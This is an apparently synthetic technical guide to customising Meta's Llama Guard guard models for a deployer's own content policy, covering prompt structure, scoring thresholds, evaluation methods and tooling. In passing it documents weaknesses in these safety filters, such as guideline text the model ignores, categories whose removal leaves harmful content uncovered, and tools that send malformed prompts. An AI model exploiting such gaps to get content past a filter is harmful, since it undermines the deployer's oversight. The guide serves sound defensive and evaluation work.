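# Adapting Llama Guard to a deployer's own content policy

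## How Llama Guard reads a content policy

Llama Guard is a family of language models from Meta that check users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Models like these, which classify another model's inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed, are called guard models. For a given conversation, Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the categories violated. Meta publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, so an organisation can run Llama Guard on its own machines and modify it. The deployer is the organisation that runs a guard model in its own product and decides what the product may say.

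A guard model can filter a chatbot's input, its output, or both. Meta's model card for the newest version, reproduced in *Llama-Guard-4-12B* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes the trade-off. Filtering the input stops a bad request before the chatbot answers. Filtering the output gives the chatbot a chance to handle a bad request well, and blocks the answer only if the answer itself breaks the rules. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also increased refusals more.

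Llama Guard takes its rules as text in the prompt, a design prompted by dissatisfaction with older moderation tools. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023), the paper that introduced the first version, examined services such as Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation API. Those services did not distinguish a user's message from an AI agent's reply, each enforced one fixed policy, and customers could not train them further. A deployer's policy is its whole set of rules on content. The prompt contains a taxonomy, which is a list of categories, and each category may have a guideline that defines what counts as a violation.

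### The four parts of the prompt

Every Llama Guard prompt contains categories with their guidelines, a statement of whose message to classify, the conversation, and the required output format. Inan and colleagues illustrate this with a short exchange about buying a tiger:

| Part of the prompt | What it contains in the example |
|---|---|
| Whose message | An instruction to look for unsafe content in the agent's messages |
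| Categories and guidelines | O1: Violence and Hate. O2: Sexual Content. O3: Criminal Planning. Under each, lines on what the agent should not do and what it can do |
| Conversation | The user asks how to buy a tiger in America; the agent suggests stealing one from the zoo |
| Output format | "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line; if unsafe, the violated categories on a second line |

The model outputs "unsafe", then "O3" on the next line. If the deployer changes the instruction to have the model assess the user's message instead, it outputs "safe", because a question about buying a tiger falls under none of the three categories. The same model can classify either the user's message or the assistant's reply, depending on a few words in the prompt.

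Later versions keep this layout with small changes. The category codes now begin with S, and the instruction limits the verdict to the last message in the conversation. Meta's *Llama Guard 4* documentation also requires the deployer to leave out the agent's reply when classifying the user's message, but to include both when classifying the reply, because the user's message gives the reply its context. Lines of ordinary text mark where the category list and the conversation begin and end, which helps the model separate the parts.

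Meta also allows two forms of the category list. The short form has only names, such as "S6: Specialized Advice", and the long form adds a guideline under each name. With the short form, the model's definition of each category comes entirely from training, so a deployer whose definition differs from Meta's needs the long form. Anyone who copies the introductory code on Hugging Face may use Meta's default categories without realizing it. In that example, the programmer supplies only a question about making a bomb. The software inserts the default categories, and the output is "unsafe" and "S9", the code for Indiscriminate Weapons.

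### The classifier score

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the first Llama Guard both "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the whole verdict hangs on the first one, and its probability can serve as a measure of how strongly the model leans towards a violation:

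score = P(first token is "unsafe" | categories, guidelines, whose message, conversation, output format)

The classifier score runs from 0 to 1. The deployer picks a threshold and treats a message as a violation when the score exceeds it. Meta used 0.5 in its tests of Llama Guard 2, according to the model card in Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*. Reading the printed word instead of the score gives nearly the same result as a threshold of 0.5, because training pushes almost all the probability onto the two permitted words. Some software, such as Mozilla.ai's wrapper for these models, returns the verdict and the categories but no score, according to its page *Llama Guard*. A deployer who wants to change the threshold has to read the token probabilities directly.

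The score covers the whole list of categories. To get a score for a single category, Inan and colleagues put only that category in the prompt and had the model generate one token. They repeated this for each category, so scoring fourteen categories takes fourteen runs of the model.

The formula also shows why editing the prompt can change the verdict. A conventional classifier has one output per category, fixed during training, so nobody can add a category just by describing it. In Llama Guard, the categories are to the right of the bar with the conversation, so changing them changes the probability the model computes, even though its weights stay the same. How much the probability changes, and whether it changes in the right direction, depends on how the model learned to use the category text during training.

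In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, a user, celmore25, wrote a category against discussing competitors of the bank JP Morgan, then tested a conversation in which a customer asks about moving savings to Goldman Sachs. Llama Guard 2 labeled it "safe". A member of Meta's Llama team replied that the score was 0.020, and that a longer guideline, which forbade mentioning competitors and named Goldman Sachs as one, raised it sevenfold to 0.148. Adding a note to the conversation that said outright that it engaged with a competitor gave 0.202. At a threshold of 0.5, every version would still have let the message through. This is only one message and one category, but it shows that an edit can raise the score without changing the classification.

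### What the training data taught the model about edits

Inan and colleagues built the first training set from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. They kept the opening human message of each conversation and had an internal Llama model write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, staff who probe models for harmful behaviour, then labelled each message and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. Three quarters of the 13,997 labelled pairs were used for training and the rest for evaluation. Inan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a general model with seven billion parameters, for about one pass over the data.

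The six categories were Violence & Hate, Sexual Content, Guns & Illegal Weapons, Regulated or Controlled Substances, Suicide & Self-Harm, and Criminal Planning. User messages were distributed very unevenly among them, with 3,915 in Criminal Planning and 89 in Suicide & Self-Harm. Roughly 67 of those 89 were left for training after the split.

If every training prompt had carried the same six categories in the same order, the model could have ignored the list altogether. Inan and colleagues therefore varied it. Take a message that asks how to steal a car, which violates Criminal Planning:

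- In some prompts they dropped a random number of categories that the message did not violate. The label stayed "unsafe".
- In others they dropped every category that the message did violate, here Criminal Planning, and changed the label to "safe".
- They shuffled the category numbers from one example to the next, so that "O3" could not become a permanent name for Criminal Planning.

The model can learn from these examples that content is a violation only if it matches a category in the list. Training therefore directly covered the case where a deployer deletes a category.

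The first Llama Guard's training data had no examples of added or redefined categories. Every training prompt drew its categories from the same six, with the same guidelines, so a model could fit all of the data by memorising what the six names mean and checking which of them appear, without using the guideline text. Inan and colleagues report success with new categories, but whatever ability the model has with them must come from Llama 2's general language skill and not from practice at the task.

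Meta tried to close this gap in Llama Guard 2. According to the model card that Hugging Face reproduces, Meta relabelled the original training set under a new taxonomy and then added synthetic examples. To make them, it prompted Llama 2 70B, a larger general model, to write a different policy description for an existing example that would reverse its label. For instance, a reply that explains how to grow cannabis violates a guideline that bars help with producing drugs, but is allowed under one that bars only help with selling them. When the same reply appears in training with both guidelines and opposite labels, the model has to use the guideline text because memorised definitions aren't enough to label both correctly.

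This is the right kind of example for a deployer, but Meta's card doesn't give the number of these examples or any test with and without them. In the JP Morgan discussion, Meta's team member credited the synthetic data with better results on public moderation datasets, but conceded that generalisation could still be limited for categories far from ordinary content moderation. It is also unclear how much of this training the later models had, because the cards for versions 3 and 4 don't mention policy descriptions that flip a label. The version 3 card, Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, describes new data for more languages, for search and for code tools, plus harmless requests that chatbots tend to refuse, which Meta included to reduce false alarms. The version 4 card describes a blend of the version 3 data with more multilingual examples and examples containing several images.

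### Versions and default categories

| Version | Release | Base model | Default categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 11 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12 billion parameters | 14 |

The dates for versions 2 and 3 come from the hosting company Featherless's *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* page and Curiosity's *Llama Guard 3*. Version 3 also comes in two other sizes. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* is a small model with 13 categories, and Meta still recommends it for phones and similar devices. An 11B model handles images. Version 4 replaces the 8B and 11B models with a single model that accepts text and images together.

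From version 2 onwards, the categories follow a taxonomy of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Llama Guard 2 left out two of the taxonomy's categories, Defamation and Elections, because judging them requires current facts. Version 3 added both, and a category of Meta's own for the abuse of code tools. According to the model cards for versions 3 and 4, Defamation, Elections and Intellectual Property may still require knowledge that the model lacks.

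These are the 14 defaults, with the guidelines condensed from the long form in Meta's documentation:

| Code | Category | Content that the guideline forbids |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent Crimes | Help with, or encouragement of, unlawful violence to people or animals |
| S2 | Non-Violent Crimes | The same for fraud, theft, arson, drug and weapons offences, hacking |
| S3 | Sex Crimes | The same for trafficking, sexual assault, harassment, lewd conduct |
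| S4 | Child Exploitation | Child nudity; anything that depicts or encourages sexual abuse of children |
| S5 | Defamation | Provably false claims that could damage a living person's reputation |
| S6 | Specialized Advice | Specialised advice on money, health or law |
| S7 | Privacy | Sensitive personal details of private individuals |
| S8 | Intellectual Property | Infringement of other parties' rights |
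| S9 | Indiscriminate Weapons | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or large explosive weapons |
| S10 | Hate | Hatred based on protected characteristics; negative stereotypes |
| S11 | Self-Harm | Encouragement of suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
| S12 | Sexual Content | Depictions of nude adults; erotic or explicit sexual description |
| S13 | Elections | Factual errors about how, when or where people vote |
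| S14 | Code Interpreter Abuse | Attempts to crash or break out of a system that runs code |

Meta's model card gives a second set of definitions that differs slightly from the first. The card's version of Specialized Advice also covers replies that present dangerous activities or objects as safe. Its Privacy category is narrower, covering only nonpublic information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. Its Hate category requires content that demeans or dehumanises people, and does not mention stereotypes. Its drug crimes include using regulated substances, while the prompt documentation gives creating or trafficking narcotics as examples. A deployer who keeps a default category unchanged is therefore relying on a definition that Meta words in two ways, and Meta does not state which wording the training prompts used.

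Llama Guard 4 is still the current version as of December 2026. Meta's newer models are named Muse, and none of the releases so far appears to have included a new guard model. Meta introduced Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). In August, it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for running AI agents on consumer hardware (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The full list of the release's contents in Muse Glimmer's model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Optime-30B*, includes no guard model. Meta advises deployers to add guardrails, such as human confirmation before an irreversible action, but does not name a guard model. The Muse Wonder models followed in October (Riley, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, 2026).

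Llama Guard 4 had no successor in August 2026, and Meta's developer site still offered it. The site also documents *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which detects attempts to hijack a model and does not take a policy. Groq, a company that runs open models for its customers, withdrew Llama Guard 4 in March 2026 and recommended gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that also takes the deployer's own policy in its prompt.

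### How to measure a guard model

Suppose a deployer collects 1,000 messages, and its reviewers decide that 100 of them violate the policy. The guard model flags 120 messages, of which 80 are violations and 40 are allowed. Four standard measures follow from these counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are violations: 80/120, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of violations that the model flags: 80/100, or 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is the false negative rate.
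- The false positive rate is the share of allowed messages that the model flags: 40/900, or 0.044.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. It is high only when both are high.

All four depend on the threshold. If the deployer raises it until the model flags only 60 messages, 54 of them violations, precision rises to 0.90 and recall falls to 0.54. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes the model's performance across all thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that assigns scores at random gets about the share of violations in the test set, here 0.10. Inan and colleagues use AUPRC because it focuses on the unsafe class and helps with choosing a threshold, but it doesn't measure performance at the specific threshold the product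 uses.

Precision depends on how common violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were violations, a model with the same recall and false positive rate would catch 8 of them and flag 44 allowed messages, for a precision of 0.15. Nearly half of the messages in Meta's first dataset were violations. Few products see that high a share, so precision and F1 will be higher on such a dataset than in the deployer's product.

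A model can also score well overall but poorly on one category. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.915 and a false positive rate of 0.040, but it missed 27.7% of Self-Harm violations, compared with 4.2% of Violent Crimes violations. The Self-Harm miss rate was this high even though Meta counted an "unsafe" verdict with the wrong category as a hit.

Each of Meta's figures applies only to one test set and the taxonomy behind it. On replies, the first Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.953 on its own test set and 0.854 on the one for Llama Guard 2. Meta attributes the fall to the growth from 6 categories to 11. Llama Guard 2's F1 fell from 0.915 on its own test set to 0.877 on the one for version 3. The gap is largest for Llama Guard 3, which has an F1 of 0.939 for English replies in its own card. The card for Llama Guard 4 uses another test set and gives every category equal weight.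 It reports a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% in English for the newer model. Meta puts that F1 eight points above version 3, which implies an F1 of about 53% for Llama Guard 3 on that test.

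## Comparing the policy with the default categories and building a test set

In the Llama Guard 3 model card, Meta expects a guard model to score better on a test set whose policy matches the one it was trained on, so a deployer with a different policy can't rely on the published scores. Before editing the prompt, the deployer needs to know where its policy differs from the default categories, and needs labelled messages to test whether an edit worked.

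### Sorting the rules

The comparison has to use the category guidelines, because the names alone leave out too much. Each of the deployer's rules has to be checked against the defaults, and each default against the policy, since a default category may forbid something the deployer allows. Each item then falls into one of four cases.

| Case | Example | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Already covered | A shop forbids help with credit card fraud, and S2 lists fraud | Keep the category |
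| Covered, but too strict or too lax | A health service gives medical advice, which S6 forbids | Rewrite the guideline |
| Not wanted | A publisher of erotic fiction allows what S12 forbids | Delete the category |
| Absent from the defaults | A bank forbids talk of its competitors | Add a category |

A default category that is too strict may still be worth keeping in a narrower form. For example, S6 (Specialized Advice) forbids specialised medical advice, so nearly every useful reply from a health service's chatbot about medicines violates it. Deleting S6 would stop those false alarms, but S6 also covers legal and financial advice and, in the wording of Meta's model card, replies that present dangerous activities as safe. The health service probably still wants to block all of these, so it needs a version of S6 that permits medical information and keeps the rest. It could also add a narrower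 medical rule, such as a ban on telling patients to change a prescribed dose. A financial adviser would need to change a different part of S6 to permit explanations of pensions and funds. It may want to forbid promises of a return, and it has no reason to permit medical advice.

S2 (Non-Violent Crimes) conflicts with the business of a licensed cannabis seller. The card that Hugging Face reproduces divides S2 into personal, financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes. Its examples of drug crimes are creating or using regulated substances, and customers will regularly ask the seller's chatbot about using cannabis. Deleting S2 would also remove the rules against fraud, theft, unlicensed firearms and hacking. The seller has to rewrite the guideline to exempt lawful sale and use of cannabis while still forbidding help with other drugs and with sales to minors.

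The S2 guideline covers crimes but doesn't name a jurisdiction, and it lists use as an example of a crime. The text doesn't make clear whether a legal sale violates S2, so the seller has to test how the model classifies questions about a legal product. The same customers will ask whether cannabis helps with insomnia, which makes S6 relevant too.

A rule marked "already covered" matches the text of a default guideline, but the model may still apply that guideline incorrectly, so a category that the deployer leaves unchanged still needs test messages. For example, decisions under S5 (Defamation), S8 (Intellectual Property) and S13 (Elections) can depend on facts that the model lacks. Meta recommends a more complex system for products where these categories matter a great deal.

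### Collecting and labelling the messages

Unclear rules lead to inconsistent labels. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to label content under any written policy, and they developed a way to find unclear wording. They asked a language model to reword a policy without changing its meaning. An automated tool then labelled the same messages under both versions, and the researchers read only the messages whose labels differed. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. They also left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, since a reader can't settle either from the text. High agreement shows that the wording is stable, but the labels may still differ from what the policy's owners meant, so people who know the policy still have to label the test set.

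Every category needs violations and hard negatives, which are allowed messages that closely resemble violations. For the cannabis seller, asking how to get edibles to a 16-year-old is a violation, while asking how to keep edibles away from a 16-year-old is a hard negative. Without the hard negative, a model that flags every message containing "edibles" and "16-year-old" would seem to apply the policy correctly.

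*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, is a useful model for writing such cases. Its policies include rules that match a conversation's topic but don't apply to what the chatbot did. In one conversation about location data, for example, a rule forbids advice to publish exact coordinates, but the chatbot gives no such advice. Other rules waive a violation in certain circumstances or impose a stricter standard in others. A deployer can do the same by writing two messages for each exception in its guidelines, one that narrowly qualifies and one that narrowly doesn't.

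Language models can produce much of this material. *PAM* (2025) describes a pipeline that generates compliant and violating versions for each rule of a policy. However, the wording of generated text can reveal its label. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found that a simple word-counting classifier, without access to a policy, could largely solve four of seven public compliance benchmarks. A deployer can run the same check in minutes. If a word counter separates the violations from the allowed messages, the test set can't show whether a guard model uses the policy, and the hard negatives need vocabulary closer to that of the violations.

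*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a workable labelling routine. Twenty senior moderators labelled an initial set of cases over five rounds, and a random 10% of each round's labels went through double-blind review. When the policy changes, moderators search for the affected cases by keyword and similarity, and relabel only those. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also describes periodic checks on a refreshed expert-labelled set to catch changes in the content or the policy.

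Experts will still disagree about some labels. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of images and policies, split into two halves. People who judged the images without seeing the official labels matched them 88% of the time on one half and 90% on the other. On a test set like that, further improvement in a guard model with 90% accuracy may not be measurable. It helps to mark the messages on which the labellers disagreed, because an error on a clear case is more serious than an error on a disputed one.

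The deployer should then divide the set into two parts, one for writing guidelines, picking examples and choosing the threshold, and one that stays untouched until the end. If someone tries twenty wordings and keeps the best, its score is partly due to luck, and only testing on new messages can show how much. Near-copies, such as a violation and its paraphrase, must go into the same part. Chakrabarti and colleagues held back policy variants as well as messages, because a model they had trained on a policy might have memorised its outcomes.

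### How many messages are enough

Suppose the test set has 100 violations and the model catches 80. The measured recall is 0.80, but another 100 violations of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives the range of true values that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of violations and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

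| Violations in the test set | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 400 | 320 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for a category's recall takes about four times as many violations in that category. Inan and colleagues' score for self-harm messages from users is based on only about 22 violations. If a model caught 18 of 22, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 0.61 to 0.93.

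Collecting 100 violations for each of 14 categories means 1,400 violations, plus the hard negatives. A deployer with less time can concentrate on the categories it rewrites or adds, and keep smaller samples for the rest to check that the changes haven't worsened classification there.

Comparing two prompts on the same messages requires a different calculation, because only the messages on which their verdicts differ help show which prompt is better. Suppose a new guideline raises the number of violations caught from 80 to 84. If it caught 12 that the old one missed and missed 8 that the old one caught, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. If it caught 4 more and missed none of the original 80, the probability is one in eight. Neither result is good evidence that the new guideline is better.

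### What each scoring method can miss

A test set also needs a scoring rule. Inan and colleagues describe three, which differ in how they treat a message that violates a category other than the one being tested. Suppose a test set has 1,000 messages, of which 50 violate the drug rule, 150 violate other rules and 800 are allowed. A crude detector ignores its prompt and always flags all 200 violating messages.

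| Scoring method | Violations | Allowed messages | Crude detector's precision | Crude detector's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any category | All 200 | 800 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drug rule against all other messages | 50 | 950 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Drug rule against benign messages only | 50 | 800 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Any-category scoring accepts an "unsafe" verdict regardless of which category the model assigns. That may be enough for a product that blocks every flagged message in the same way. But it doesn't show whether the model catches violations of a new rule only because they also resemble a default category. If so, the model will miss violations that don't resemble one.

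Scoring one category against all other messages is stricter. The prompt contains only the drug rule, and the model has to answer "safe" to fraud, hate and everything else. The crude detector's precision falls to 0.25. This method can mark a model wrong when categories overlap. For example, a threat against a religious group may reasonably count as both hate and violence. It can also miss errors that arise only when the prompt contains the full list of categories.

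If the evaluator drops the 150 other violations instead of counting them as allowed, the crude detector looks perfect again. Inan and colleagues used this method to evaluate commercial moderation services because they could not match the services' fixed categories to a new taxonomy. They warn that it may remove hard negatives and give optimistic results. It also hides the confusion between categories that a deployer's new guideline can introduce.

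A good score against all other messages is some evidence that a model uses the category list, but it doesn't show that the model uses the guidelines. A model that relies on the name "Non-Violent Crimes" might give the same verdicts whether the guideline under it permits or forbids cannabis.

### Judging the same message under two policies

To test whether the guideline text affects the verdict, the deployer can keep the message fixed and change the policy so that the correct verdict reverses. "How much of this edible should a beginner take?" violates a guideline that forbids all help with using cannabis, but is allowed under the seller's own. The model gets credit only if it classifies the message correctly under both policies. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict twice and gets no pairs right, however well it recognises harmful content. In the other three methods, the message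 and the correct label change together, so a model can score well by recognising typical violations.

Ordinary accuracy can almost completely hide this failure. On Song and colleagues' benchmark, Llama Guard 4 gave the right verdict 51.4% of the time but scored 1.6 out of 100 on pairs with opposite correct verdicts. That benchmark uses images and combines seven policies in each prompt, so the figure doesn't apply directly to text.

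Each pair of test cases must require opposite verdicts, because altering the rule and counting changed verdicts is not enough. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) deleted, swapped or negated the rule in cases from 20 regulatory and platform-policy domains. Four general models were right in 90% to 92% of the original cases, yet they changed their verdicts in only 7% to 9% of the tests with an altered rule. The models may have ignored the rule, or the facts of each case may have made the answer obvious without it. When a pair requires opposite verdicts, a model that gives the same answer to both cases must be wrong on one of them.

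A version that takes less work reuses violations the deployer already has. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, removed only the rule or rules that a message violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built for custom policies, switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. This is a lenient test for Llama Guard because its training included examples with deleted categories.

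Even opposite verdicts leave a loophole. If one policy always sounds permissive and the other always sounds strict, a model can pass by reacting to the tone of the policy without applying it to the message. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu and colleagues close this loophole by crossing two rules with two scenarios. The cannabis seller could do the same with two products:

| Message | Policy A: advice on edibles only | Policy B: advice on vapes only |
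|---|---|---|
| Recommends an edible | Safe | Unsafe |
| Recommends a vape | Unsafe | Safe |

Each policy and each message appears once with each verdict, so neither alone predicts the answer. Guessing gets all four cells right one time in 16. Sadhu and colleagues built 200 such sets. The guard model from *LPG*, which receives the policy in its prompt, got all four right in 1% of them. A general model that reasoned step by step scored 74.4% on a sample of 40, so the task is solvable. Llama Guard 3 also failed, but that experiment never gave it the rule, so its result doesn't show how well it follows an edited prompt.

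A verdict can also change because of how the policy is worded, even when its meaning stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested for this in general models that judge the behaviour of AI agents. They first reran identical prompts to measure random variation. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which should leave verdicts unchanged, and finally moved from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should turn "unsafe" into "safe" and rarely the reverse. The move to a lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the right direction. But rewording changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning did, and for three of the four models the most disruptive edit was moving an exception to the front of the policy. A deployer that sees 8% of verdicts change after a rewrite should check how many change after a paraphrase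 that keeps the policy's meaning.

Paired tests are a poor measure of overall performance because they contain only messages on which two policies disagree. The deployer still needs to measure recall and the false positive rate for its own policy.

### From the test set to ordinary traffic

Precision falls as violations become rarer, so the deployer has to estimate it for its own traffic. Suppose a product handles 10,000 messages and 100 of them (1%) violate the policy. A guard model with a recall of 0.80 flags 80 of these. If its false positive rate is 4%, the rate Meta reports for Llama Guard 3 on English replies, it also flags 396 of the 9,900 allowed messages. Only 80 of the 476 flags are correct, a precision of about 17%.

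*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula. With π for the share of messages that violate the policy, R for recall and F for the false positive rate:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

| Share of violations | Correct flags per 10,000 messages | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 1% | 80 | 396 | 17% |
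| 5% | 400 | 380 | 51% |

Deployers rarely know the exact share of messages that are violations, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of shares. It also warns that deliberately difficult harmless cases can produce more false alarms than typical traffic. The false positive rate in the formula therefore has to come from a separate random sample of real messages, not from these hard negatives. The random sample also gives an estimate of how common violations are. The deployer still needs the collected violations, because if 1% of messages are violations, finding 100 of them in a random sample would mean labelling about 10,000 messages.

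The random sample has to be large too. If the model wrongly flags 8 of 200 allowed messages, the measured rate is 4%, but the Wilson interval runs from 2.0% to 7.7%. In the example above, that range means about 200 to 760 wrong flags, and a precision between 28% and 10%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of the flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low takes thousands of allowed messages, since 8 wrong flags in 1,000 still give an interval of 0.4% to 1.6%.

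## Editing categories and adding examples in the prompt

Once a deployer has sorted its rules and labelled a test set, it can start changing the prompt. Meta's advice on this is short. When stevenxu124 asked for samples in *How to use a custom taxonomy?*, Meta's team replied that the deployer should change the taxonomy in the prompt template and describe each guideline in detail.

The prompt template is a small program, distributed with the model, that turns a list of messages into the full prompt. A deployer can pass arguments to the template or write the full prompt directly, which takes more care but allows any edit. Either way, it helps to make one edit at a time and rerun the tuning part of the test set after each, because two simultaneous edits can mask each other's effects.

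### Removing, rewriting and adding categories

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a deployer removes a category by listing its code in the `excluded_category_keys` argument. In an example from Hugging Face's release notes, *LlamaGuard-4 (based on v4.51.3)*, Llama Guard 4 checks a question about making a bomb. With the default categories, it outputs "unsafe" and "S9". With `excluded_category_keys=["S9", "S2", "S1"]`, the template leaves those three categories out of the prompt, and the model outputs "safe".

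The example removes three categories, although the original verdict named only S9 (Indiscriminate Weapons). This is probably because the categories overlap, since making a bomb can also be a weapons crime under S2 or preparation for violence under S1. Similarly, S1 and S2 both still cover hate-motivated crimes after a deployer removes S10 (Hate). After removing a category, the deployer should therefore run that category's test messages and check which codes the model returns. If another category still catches them, its guideline needs an exception.

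Removing a category can also leave some harmful content uncovered. In the first Llama Guard's taxonomy, Inan and colleagues define Criminal Planning to cover only crimes that fit no other category. If a deployer removes Violence & Hate to allow rude jokes, a plan for an assault may no longer fall under any category.

To rewrite a guideline, the deployer uses the long form of the category list. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the layout for Llama Guard 4: the code, the name and a full stop, then the guideline on the lines below. The licensed cannabis seller could write:

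```
S2: Non-Violent Crimes.
AI models should not help people commit fraud, theft, arson or
hacking, make unlicensed firearms, or make, sell or use illegal drugs.
AI models should not help anyone supply cannabis to a minor.
AI models can explain the effects, dosage and lawful purchase of
cannabis to adults.
```

The last sentence is a permission. The first Llama Guard's guidelines had many permissions, but Meta's default guidelines for Llama Guard 4 contain only prohibitions. The seller should therefore check whether the permission lowers the scores of its hard negatives, and compare it with a version that puts the exception inside the prohibition ("illegal drugs other than cannabis").

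The template for Llama Guard 3 1B accepts a new list of categories through a second argument, `categories`. A copy of the model card on Hugging Face gives the example `categories={"S1": "My custom category"}`. The new list replaces the defaults, so a deployer that wants to change one category has to supply the others too.

| Argument | Effect | Documented for Llama Guard 3 1B | Documented for Llama Guard 4 |
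|---|---|---|---|
| `excluded_category_keys` | Removes the listed categories | Yes | Yes |
| `categories` | Replaces the whole list | Yes | No |

A template can ignore an argument it doesn't use without producing an error, so a deployer that passes `categories` to Llama Guard 4 might keep using Meta's defaults without noticing. To check, the deployer can set `tokenize=False`, which makes the library return the prompt as text, and search it for the new wording. If the wording is missing, the deployer has to write the full prompt. Meta's documentation for version 4 supports this, since it treats the category list as a variable that deployers can customise.

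A new category needs an unused code, a short name and a guideline that makes clear whose behaviour it covers. The code should be "S" followed by a number, starting at S15 if the deployer keeps all 14 defaults. Meta's compressed version of Llama Guard 3 1B can output only 20 different tokens, among them "safe", "unsafe", "S" and the digits, so it can't produce a code like "BANK". Adding a category can change the score of any message, even one unrelated to the new rule, so the deployer should also rerun the tests for its existing categories.

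### Which tools accept new categories

Many deployers run Llama Guard through other software, which may write the prompt for them. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration* and LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features* describe a way to supply new categories. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* and the pages on Llama Guard from Guardrails AI and Mozilla.ai do not. *Configure Safety Shields*, a fips-agents tutorial for OGX (a server that builds on Meta's Llama Stack), doesn't describe one either.

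| Tool | Llama Guard version in the documentation | What the deployer can change |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | 1 | The whole prompt |
| LiteLLM | 1, on Amazon SageMaker | The category list, read from a file |
| Guardrails AI | 1 | Which of the six original categories apply |
| Llama Stack and OGX (fips-agents) | 3 and 4 | Which default categories to exclude |
| Cloudflare Guardrails (Cloudflare) | 3 8B | Whether to flag, ignore or block each of S1 to S13 |
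| any-guardrail (Mozilla.ai) | 3 1B and 3 8B | Nothing in the category list |

LiteLLM's feature requires a paid licence, according to the current page on its Enterprise edition. When LiteLLM first merged the code, it sent Llama Guard only the last message, without the conversation before it. A bug also left the literal text "{role}" in the closing instruction, where "User" should have been. Later versions may differ, but a deployer can only find such errors by logging the final prompt.

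In Llama Stack, Han's change *ci: test safety with starter* allowed any model to serve as a Llama Guard filter, but the code gives models it doesn't recognise the default categories of Llama Guard 3 8B. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own taxonomy would therefore be running it with Meta's categories.

Mozilla.ai's Llama Guard wrapper leaves out version 4 because it handles only text and doesn't include the image software that version 4 needs. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for *gpt-oss-safeguard* does accept a written policy. If a deployer's tool fixes the category list, the deployer can keep Llama Guard by running it on a general-purpose server such as vLLM and sending it the full prompt, as NVIDIA's configuration does.

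### The bank that didn't want to discuss competitors

celmore25's test of Llama Guard 2 shows how far better wording can move a score. The taxonomy had two categories, Politics and Competitors of JP Morgan, each with a guideline of one sentence. In the conversation, a customer asks about savings rates and the bank's agent offers 0.5%. The customer then asks, "What about if I did that with goldman sachs?" Llama Guard 2 had to classify that last question. A member of Meta's team reported these scores:

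| Prompt | Score | Odds of "safe" against "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Original guideline: the conversation should not engage with competitors | 0.020 | 49 to 1 |
| Longer guideline: no mention of competitors either, with Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Citigroup as examples | 0.148 | 5.8 to 1 |
| Note after the conversation, explaining that it engages with a competitor | 0.202 | 4.0 to 1 |

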